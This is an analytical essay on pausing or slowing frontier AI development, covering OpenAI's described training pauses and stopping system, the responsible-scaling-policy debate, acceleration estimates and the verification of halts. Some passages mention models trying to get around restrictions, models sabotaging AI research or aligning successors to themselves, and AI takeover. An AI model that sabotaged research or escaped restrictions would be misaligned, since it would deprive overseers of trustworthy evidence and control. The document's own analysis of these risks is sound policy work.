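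The company also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research task in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. OpenAI stops them through the infrastructure they run on, so a halt does not depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into each program. The 35 seconds come from a delay in rechecking each model's permission to run, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

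Such a halt would interrupt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's output, but presumably not pretraining, which relies mostly on existing text.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone has decided to stop. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied on 20 September, OpenAI should have stopped the run within about 50 minutes of the breach (15 minutes to notice it, 3 to begin investigating and 30 to decide). Stopping the run took more than three times as long. A faster switch will prevent a similar delay only if staff spent most of that time carrying out the decision to stop rather than making it.

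### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases three days before it resumed training. It wants each case to cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

In November the company described three stages in a model's life and said a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. The review assesses both the model and the safeguards around it.

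| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers | Alignment, automatic filters and investigations of misuse |

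OpenAI relies on isolation in the first stage because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI's own staff and board judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the company says it may stop training or hold back a release if it is not.

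The review before internal deployment is the most relevant to research automation, since a model that passes it can work directly on the company's code. But a model can do a lot of research before that review. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents at the research stage to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. A similar group could do AI research while still at that stage, and the review would then come after much of the acceleration in research.

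### What Anthropic did during the pauses

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Four days before OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios (2026) noted that the two companies might release models on different schedules as both prepared to go public.

By late September, the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, but OpenAI had little reason to expect the US government to impose one on its rivals. That week, according to Condon, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

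OpenAI stopped some of its work without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. A clause in its framework allows it to relax its requirements when a rival is less careful, but OpenAI did not cite it. The company has since said that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

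### Whether the pauses were more than brief interruptions

On an optimistic reading, short stops are practical even in a close race. OpenAI stopped twice in about three months, before a planned share sale, and resumed different kinds of work as each became safer. If it had a three-month lead, a complete stop of twelve days would have used up about an eighth of that lead, and the real stop was only partial. The pauses are at least some evidence against the view that no company will hold back unless its rivals do.

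The September conditions were also fairly specific. Engineers can test whether a particular gap still exists much more easily than they can decide whether risk is "acceptable". Staff who have stopped and restarted training once will probably find it easier the next time, and the company now has better equipment for it.

Critics can describe the same events as "then continue". OpenAI chose the conditions and decided for itself that it had met them. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so the public apparently had no chance to question the decision beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The earlier pause had not prevented another breach, and two weeks after disclosing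 that breach, OpenAI was already explaining what Astra's safeguards would mean for users.

A conditional pause is supposed to end when the safeguards are ready, so resuming after twelve days does not by itself show that the pause was meaningless. The more serious criticism is that the conditions were too narrow. OpenAI had to close the gap it knew about and look for others, but it did not have to show an outside body that its containment was reliable. The vulnerabilities reported in October suggest that it would have struggled to do so, though any complex system has weaknesses and OpenAI had added several layers of protection by then.

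Neither pause shows what OpenAI would do if the missing safeguard took a year to build. OpenAI could accept the twelve days of delay largely because engineers could find and fix the fault.

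## Whether a conditional halt is a pause or permission to continue

Both of OpenAI's pauses ended when OpenAI decided that it had met its own conditions. People had been arguing about conditional stops since October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). Some campaigners wanted companies to stop building more capable models immediately. Supporters of RSPs had to explain why a company should continue until it reached a stated level of danger, and why anyone should expect it to stop then.

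### The case for conditional halts in 2023

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for RSPs that contain that condition. In his view, someone with no such condition wants a stop, not a pause. Hubinger sympathised with that position but did not think it was realistic yet. He suggested that the best route to a full stop might be an RSP with thresholds that are "essentially impossible to meet".

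Hubinger thought that developers could reliably test what a model can do if they trained it to show its full ability. Nobody yet knew how to test reliably what a model would choose to do, such as whether it would try to talk people out of shutting it down. He wanted every RSP to admit this. Governments would then turn the policies into law, and a company whose models might be capable of taking over would have to stop scaling until researchers had developed such a test. That would be a real halt of unknown length, but one enforced by governments.

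In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that if the decision were his, there would be an immediate global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models, the chips to train them and the most important algorithms. He thought it might be right to spend decades paused, or taking small steps forward followed by further pauses. But few people shared his view of the risk, and he expected more people to agree that certain conditions would justify a pause. He wanted to establish this first and argue about the conditions later.

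Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea, took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, and that even Anthropic's early version made a pause more likely if the company could not build its safeguards quickly enough. He accepted that a lot of risk could remain after a tenfold cut, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% chance of extinction "responsible". All three men said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

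### The objections

In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023), Nate Soares argued that any progress towards AI smarter than humans was unacceptably risky. He welcomed companies naming conditions for a pause as a first step, but objected that even the most conscientious companies planned to keep scaling by default and gave only "vague conditions" for stopping. He would have preferred a company to promise not to scale unless it really needed to, and to list the signs that would show it needed to.

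Soares also doubted that a company could fix the problems before carrying on. He thought developers might well discover that the whole modern approach to AI could not safely produce superintelligence. In that case, a company in a conditional halt could not meet the conditions for resuming, and he saw no plan for what would happen next if smaller research groups were close behind.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries. In those industries, a company states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level. American reactor designs, for example, must have an estimated core damage rate of at most once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand.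 Campos argued that outsiders could not hold the company to such a word, because if something "unlikely" happened, they could not tell whether the cause was bad risk management or bad luck.

Several critics also disliked the name. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" would imply that fishing will continue. Christiano conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name.

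LessWrong users disagreed about whether Anthropic had really promised to pause. Oliver Habryka argued that its conditions for the next level of security were measures it already knew how to carry out. He would call something a pause only if Anthropic wanted to continue but could not. Another commenter thought it was misleading to advertise a commitment to pause when the company could easily meet the condition, even if the description was technically accurate. Hubinger replied that Anthropic would have to wait if it developed a dangerous model before the security measures were in place. He was right about the policy's wording, but Habryka was asking how likely that situation was.

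### The "then continue" argument

None of the critics set out the whole argument in one place, but it can take this form:

1. The company has to stop only until it meets its conditions.
2. The company writes the conditions, judges whether it has met them and can amend them.
3. The company expects to meet the conditions before its models reach the threshold.
4. The pledge therefore never stops the company when it wants to continue.

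The argument holds even if the company's expectations are wrong. A conditional halt requires the company to stop only if it has passed the threshold without the required safeguards. If the work goes well, the company has the safeguards in time. If it goes badly, the company can lower its standard for safeguards or decide that its existing ones are good enough. Either way, it never has to admit that the condition for stopping has been met.

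But the argument assumes that the company will use these powers whenever a stop would be expensive. It also assumes, separately, that a pledge does nothing if it never causes a stop.

### Why a stated exit helps

A halt can be worthwhile even if it ends. Hubinger's practical argument for stating an exit condition was that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future gains than gains they already have. An indefinite halt would cost a company money immediately, whereas a conditional one might cost it money in a few years, if its models turned out to be dangerous.

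Karnofsky also worried about how a badly designed pause would end. If a government banned only large training runs, chips and algorithms would keep improving. The government might later lift the ban because of safeguards that looked good but were inadequate, or because nothing had gone wrong and the ban's advocates seemed to have raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than if there had been no pause. An exit condition agreed in advance would at least give people something to check before they lifted the ban.

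This reply is weak because a promise that is easy to make can still be hard to keep. The commenter who objected to "responsible scaling" predicted that safety advocates would get a policy they believed implied a later pause, but that companies would interpret it differently "when it really counts". The commenter also expected governments to support the companies on the grounds that the companies were doing everything practical. Anthropic openly rewrote its policy in February 2026, before it had reached the harder thresholds, rather than reinterpreting it as the commenter had predicted.

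### Safeguards built without a halt

The best reply to the critics is that a pledge can make a company build its safeguards earlier. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the company will reach the threshold in fifteen. If the company would otherwise start work in nine months, it would finish six months after reaching the threshold. A pledge that makes it start immediately would let it finish three months before. The pledge would then prevent six months past the threshold without the safeguard, even though it never halted development.

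Karnofsky calls this a forcing function, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes how it worked at Anthropic. Researchers prioritized filters that block jailbreaks, largely because the policy required strong protection. Other staff then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and get partner companies to run the same filters. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, people who wanted to weaken one were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

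This is an insider's account, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. It is still quite persuasive, because the filters inconvenienced customers and took a lot of work across the company. Karnofsky himself is not sure they deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky is less positive about security. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements.

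So the pledge can be useful even if the company is right to expect that it will meet its conditions in time. But this does not address the commenter's objection to the advertising. A pledge that works only by making people hurry is a deadline, and a company that calls it a commitment to pause gives the public the wrong idea of what will happen.

### Whether a hard condition can bind

Some of Anthropic's conditions were too hard to meet by working through a checklist. Christiano praised version 1.0 partly for its early sketch of ASL-4, which included security against determined states and an affirmative case for safety. He expected the security to be extremely difficult and the affirmative case to need new science.

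These conditions did not work well as forcing functions. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when Anthropic tried to prepare for ASL-4, because the goals were "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the standard soon. He concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

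A condition that a company can meet leads it to build safeguards but probably won't stop it, while one it cannot meet would. But Anthropic removed its own hard conditions before declaring that it had reached the threshold. The critics were therefore largely right about what would happen to such conditions, which is awkward for the defenders.

Such conditions have some force. If Anthropic could have declared ASL-4 security adequate whenever it liked, it would have had little reason to remove the requirement and accept the criticism that followed. Karnofsky wanted the requirement removed because he thought it might force a pause or slowdown. He also disputes that the company could revise its policy at any time, since the change took a year after he first pushed for it in February 2025. Changing the policy was evidently hard, but the work was all persuasion and drafting, and no regulator or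 outside evaluator had to agree.

### A test for a conditional halt

Put together, the objections and replies suggest a test. A conditional halt works as a pause only if:

- the company could fail its conditions;
- someone other than the company can say that it has failed;
- the company cannot loosen the conditions when they require it to stop.

A company that builds its safeguards early can pass this test without ever stopping, provided some possible result would have counted as failure. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave the invented example of a company that stops scaling if a model scores above 20 on one test of deception and resumes only once it scores below 10 on a stricter test. Real tests of deception are not that good, but anyone reading the pledge could tell which scores would require the company to stop. A promise merely to publish a definition of the next safety level is much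 weaker, because the company can keep it by publishing almost any definition.

Both Soares and Campos wanted outsiders to judge. Soares proposed a panel of independent actuaries who would assess each company's risks separately from the benefits, so that nobody had to take a company's word that it was being careful enough. Campos wanted forecasters, risk managers and AI experts chosen by a body with no conflict of interest. But Soares also doubted that governments or companies could evaluate progress on alignment. Outside judges might therefore know no more than the company about alignment, the most important condition, although they would have less reason to say it had been met.

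The requirement about loosening the conditions needs the most care. Karnofsky objects that AI changes quickly, so a rule that nobody can change may force a company to take measures that no longer make anyone safer. But a company could still change its policy if changes required outside approval. Christiano wanted independent oversight of amendments, and the commenter with the fishing example wanted a convincing, externally reviewed argument before a company relaxed any cautious default. The approval requirement would also have to take effect well before the company reached the threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy more than eight months before it declared the threshold met, so a ban on changes after that declaration would not have prevented the rewrite.

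By this test, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a condition the company could fail, because it required ASL-4 security at the threshold for dramatic acceleration. But an outside reviewer would have judged only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, and Anthropic could change the condition without the agreement of an outside body such as METR. Version 3.4 improves outside review by letting reviewers see nearly all of a Risk Report and publish their disagreements, but its condition is weaker because a missing safeguard usually does not require Anthropic to stop in a close race.

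OpenAI's September pause had a condition that engineers could check, but OpenAI alone decided when the condition was met. The law Amodei proposes could satisfy the whole test, because a government agency or a licensed third party would evaluate the models and a company could not amend the law by itself. That would depend on Congress setting a standard that a company could fail.

### What would count as evidence

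Habryka and Hubinger tried to settle their argument with a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments...*, about whether the commitments in the 2023 policy would ever lead to a pause. The answer would be yes if both men agreed that the commitments had delayed more powerful models for at least a month. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask a list of people that included Soares, Karnofsky and Christiano. He also said he would answer no if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that were not clearly stronger, because that would show that the originals had not really mattered.

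Traders put the chance of such a pause at 35% early on and 11% in October 2025. By April 2026 it was close to zero, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Only a few dozen people traded, using play money, so the prices are weak evidence of informed opinion. The market's rules are more useful, because a defender and a critic had agreed on what a pause would look like. Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November 2026 is longer than a month and partly about security, but it would not count under those rules because the 2023 commitments did not cause it.

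Some critics would not have accepted a month-long pause anyway. One commenter on Manifold thought it fairly likely that Anthropic would see dangerous capabilities, pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and resume, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. On this view, what the company fixes during a pause matters much more than how long the pause lasts.

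Campos asked for published estimates from independent experts, such as the yearly chance that China, Russia or North Korea would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 gave a warning. Low estimates would have supported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards matched the danger. Without such estimates, a good safety record proves very little. Some forecasters and researchers whom Campos consulted put the yearly risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system as high as 5%. Even at 5%, the chance of getting through the first eighteen months safely would be about 93%.

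The defenders cared more about what governments did. Hubinger, replying to Campos, agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but said they disagreed over whether RSPs made better regulation easier to pass later. The record is mixed. A later comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* credits Anthropic with helping to spread such policies to other companies and into proposed legislation, but calls its presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. California's SB 53 supports the defenders' view, but according to Karnofsky, governments have not come close to requiring companies to pause under particular circumstances.

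### How the participants changed their views

Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, and that he wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, governments to have tested practices that they could turn into law, and people to agree more about the risks. This fits much of what he wrote in 2023, when he hoped that wide agreement on conditional pauses would lead to regulation. It fits less well with his definition of an if-then commitment, which includes delaying development if the safeguards are not ready in time. Readers could reasonably take that as a promise to stop.

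He has changed his mind about how to write the conditions. He used to start with what would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would object to anything they could not achieve. If some goals still proved impossible, he expected people to "figure something out". He did not foresee that people would treat the policies as firm promises that were very hard to revise. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that policies many people find frustratingly vague can have a large effect.

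Hubinger still says that Anthropic's old policy was clear about when the company would pause, and that he never claimed the text would stay the same. But he now thinks people should put less weight on the original case for RSPs, because it relied on governments turning them into law, which had become extremely unlikely. He wrote this before Amodei asked Congress for a law that would block dangerous training runs. Habryka answers that the real condition was always whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Another participant told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine", but disagreed with other parts of his argument.

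Habryka also estimates that about 60% of the people and money in AI safety went into plans based on evaluations and conditional commitments, when they could have gone into persuading governments to slow AI down directly. Others in the discussion thought that figure was too high. Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he has seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown than for conditional rules. The failure of conditional commitments does not show that pushing for a direct slowdown would have worked.

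Mowshowitz now has more hope that a company will take a stand when the moment comes than that it will keep an earlier promise to do so. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 fits that view fairly well. But Hubinger wanted an RSP to give outsiders a condition they could read, criticise and try to strengthen before the company had a reason to avoid it, and outsiders lose that if companies decide only at the time.

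## Whether stopping at this threshold would be safer than proceeding

A firm promise to stop is worth having only if stopping makes a catastrophe less likely. Some people who think automated AI research is dangerous still doubt that stopping would help. They disagree with advocates of a halt mainly about how much time it would gain and what everyone else would do in the meantime.

### Models against safeguards

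Suppose that at the old pace of progress, models would reach the next level of danger in 12 months, and the safeguards for that level need 9 months of work, which leaves the developer 3 months to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, models reach that level in 6 months and the safeguards are 3 months late. The developer can prevent this by stopping development for 3 months, or by making safety work 50% faster, so that 9 months of work takes 6.

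If progress doubles in speed, safety work has to become at least 1.5 times as fast, because the developer started with some slack. More generally, if progress becomes *a* times as fast, safety work has to become at least *a* × 9/12 times as fast. At four times the old pace, the models would arrive in 3 months and safety work would have to triple in speed.

The example doesn't specify when to take the 3 months. Stopping early leaves a safety margin in case the danger is closer than the developer thought, while stopping later gives the developer better models to study and to help build the safeguards.

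### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

After METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Cotra calculated how much faster the company's researchers must be working. AI mainly speeds up work on algorithms, so that work would have to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

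To allow for the computing power that experiments need, Cotra assumed a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a formula from economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiments matter equally, the formula is:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √computing power for experiments

With no extra computing power, doubling the pace takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.

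Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring and adding computing power, but hiring cannot keep up with a doubled pace. The help from AI therefore has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra thought the gain in labour might be about tenfold after several months at this pace. This would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

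Cotra called the figure very uncertain. The answer depends heavily on the equal weighting, which is an assumption. The initial gain would have to be 8- to 27-fold if labour counted for a third of the total weight, and about 3- to 5-fold if it counted for two thirds.

The effect could compound, with better models speeding up the researchers, who then build better models sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the timing example, suppose progress runs at twice the old pace until the models are halfway to the danger level, and at four times the old pace after that. The models then reach that level in 4.5 months (3 + 1.5), and safety work has to double in speed.

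Cotra's own calculation includes two factors that could prevent this: the shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The case for stopping first

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. In its reply to Amodei's second essay, Lifland recommends the pause to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

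This halt would last until negotiations succeeded or failed, rather than until a company finished its safeguards, because the group does not expect anyone to finish them soon. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If that is right, both the 9 months in the timing example and a 3-month halt are far too short.

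A company could agree with all this and still prefer to stop later. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that might be weaker than expected. Westover adds that other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop in future, but can see what a company gives up by stopping now. A last-minute halt might also leave too little time to negotiate.

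Another reason to stop early is that evidence about AI safety may become less reliable later. Anthropic already uses its models to grade some of the tests on their successors. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worry about the point at which models could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. If a developer halted before that point, people could mostly trust the evidence. If it halted afterward, it could spend a long time studying results that its models had distorted.

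Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Outside auditors might approve dangerous models anyway because there is so much commercial pressure to continue. This is a serious objection to proceeding on the basis of an affirmative safety case. It also makes it hard to say when a halt should end.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped would probably not stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. The comparison seems right if the risk of extinction is substantial and a halt reduces it, but it is less clear if a halt mostly changes which developer builds more advanced AI first.

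### The case for proceeding with safeguards

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Delaying those benefits would harm people. In the September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei also used to doubt that a pause would achieve anything. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that extra time is valuable now, but they disagree about how much is needed and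 whether companies have to stop to get it.

Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible makes sense only for a long or general halt, since one company can clearly stop for a short time. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for twelve days, and Anthropic announced its own delay to pretraining in the same essay as Amodei's claim. His worry about authoritarian states is an argument against democratic countries stopping alone, and it has less force against an agreement that includes China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also accepts that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

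Another argument for proceeding is that if the leading companies paused, domestic rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies need a lead to take expensive safety measures, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, which makes the downsides of a pause look larger by comparison.

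The blogger Scott Alexander takes the danger more seriously but also opposes campaigning for companies to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He also wants to keep a "plan C" available. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes this as a plan for the careful companies to build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, work on its safety, and release it at the last possible moment before their rivals overtake them.

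Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because in both cases people justify accelerating by saying they are the good guys. There is also a practical problem if two companies each regard themselves as the careful one. Each has to stay ahead of the other, so neither gets the lead it planned to use for safety work.

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a halt that avoids much of this. In his *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else follows. The company risks only part of its lead and gives its rivals a chance to stop too. Irving also disputes that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause that depends on what their rivals do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about this,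 which companies don't usually do.

### How long a halt the lead allows

How long a halt can last before rivals catch up depends on who stops. An American company that stops alone usually leads its nearest rivals by no more than a few months. If all American companies stop together, the lead that matters is the one over China. Westover puts that lead at several months, and thinks it is larger than it looks because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American work.

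Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the lead in research matters less than the lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American company, which has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, could do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the estimate implies much the same diminishing returns as Cotra's formula.

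Suppose the United States has a 4-month lead and stops for 3 months while China continues. It resumes with a lead of 1 month. At 1.9 times China's pace, it gains 0.9 months of lead every month and regains its original lead in a little over 3 months. On these figures, a short national halt seems to reduce the lead only temporarily. But to regain it, American companies have to return to full speed, which brings the next level of danger closer again. Parrack argues for slower research with existing models still in use, not for a complete stop.

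Parrack also points out that careful development may slow companies down less than it seems to, because OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But theft could erase most of the lead overnight, whether or not American companies stop.

None of this helps a single company much against its American rivals, which have their own computing power. A company acting alone could probably withstand a halt of weeks, and Irving's condition limits the damage if no other company joins. Lifland considers a halt of many years necessary, and that would almost certainly require an agreement with China.

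### Whether safety research can keep up

If a developer proceeds, safety work needs to go 50% faster in the timing example, or twice as fast if progress compounds. A tenfold gain in labour seems more than enough, since by Cotra's formula it would make research about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2) even with no extra computing power for experiments. That speedup could apply to safety research as well as to capabilities.

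Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that having people check everything the models do slows the work down, but checking less may give the models the power to take over. A developer can avoid this dilemma only if it has methods good enough to justify relying on what the models produce.

Suppose AI makes part of the 9 months of safety work ten times as fast, but people still have to do the rest at the old speed. The table compares the time the work would then take with the 6 months available if the pace of progress doubles and the 4.5 months if it compounds.

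| Share that people must do | Time for the safeguards | Ready in 6 months | Ready in 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Half | About 5 months | Yes | No |
| Two thirds | 6.3 months | No | No |

People probably have to do a smaller share of capabilities research than of safety research, because a better algorithm usually shows up in test scores, while a flaw in a model's alignment may not. Some security work also involves installing hardware and vetting staff, which AI can't speed up much. It therefore seems risky to assume that safety research will speed up as much as capabilities research, although it wouldn't need to if the developer had enough time to spare.

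Automated safety research is also a reason to stop at some point. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that automation is important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. But even if AI did all the alignment work, the amount of time it had would still matter. A developer could stop improving its models and use the existing ones to work on safeguards. In the timing example, this would make the safeguards ready sooner without bringing the danger closer. The difficulty would be finding models capable enough to help and safe enough to rely on.

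### Whether anyone could verify a halt

Companies and countries are more likely to stop if they can check that others have stopped. Carlsmith thinks computing power, which comes from a small and specialised supply chain, is much easier to check than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more useful. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, a secret programme with 6% of the computing power could do as much after two years as 54% could have done at the start. A real halt would slow that improvement but probably not end it.

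A total halt on research would be the easiest to check. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their computing power for serving customers, so that any research would be a violation. But this would also stop the safety experiments that the halt was supposed to allow time for. If the rules exempt safety research, someone has to check that companies are not disguising capability research as safety work. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from work done under the exemption, since few would want to give useful capability research to their competitors.

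*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the full version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, though they published the scheme only in November. An error of that size may be tolerable in a slowdown, but it is more serious in a halt meant to last for years.

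Carlsmith adds that agreeing on when to restart is harder than agreeing to stop. An international body could probably not judge whether a new model was safe without seeing some of its developer's secrets, which companies and governments would be reluctant to share. He also worries that such a body would concentrate power. He still thinks that governments should at least develop the ability to stop AI development if the evidence gets worse.

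### Slower courses between stopping and proceeding

Most of the recent proposals would slow AI research without ending it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for dangers including automated research, and for government power to block the deployment of unsafe models. His November proposals extended that power to training and internal use and added the waiting period.

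The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. For the waiting periods, it assumes that companies apply them throughout the acceleration.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
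| 60- to 90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| Limit of 15% on the share of computing power used for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

These are medians or rough estimates from people who want a much longer slowdown, and Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is slightly too low. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that postponing one training run gains very little time if research continues, while limiting the computing power for research gains far more. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting.

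In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) roughly calculates that Anthropic would gain 84 days if six more generations of models remain before it loses control and nothing happens during each 14-day wait. Häggström compares Amodei's proposal to slowing down slightly while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop the car.

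Longer waits would be more effective. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap and Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine, partly because older models are less able to sabotage the research. The LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds that limits on computing power are about as good as waits or slightly better. It concludes that ideally both would be used, because a limit slows research immediately while a wait is more useful in the long term.

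Requiring human approval of research decisions would indirectly limit the speed of research. Anthropic's stated intention to keep people overseeing model design rules out fully autonomous model-building but allows a great deal of automation. Suppose a manager who used to approve one experiment a day now receives ten proposals a day. The manager can make nine of them wait, which slows the research, or spend a tenth of the time on each, which weakens the oversight. A rule that only requires a person's signature would allow the second. Amodei proposed a waiting period partly because it is hard to distinguish ordinary help from AI from AI building its successor alone.

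Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and would rather combine safety standards with limits on resources and speed. Leicht warns that resource limits seem fairly easy to game. But if nobody prepares a workable scheme, Leicht expects frightened politicians to choose a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two companies.

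Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit the risk itself, with outside assessors judging how much each company is creating. Companies could then go faster when they had a strong safety case, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were less efficient. They give the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%. Assessors also do not yet have a reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.
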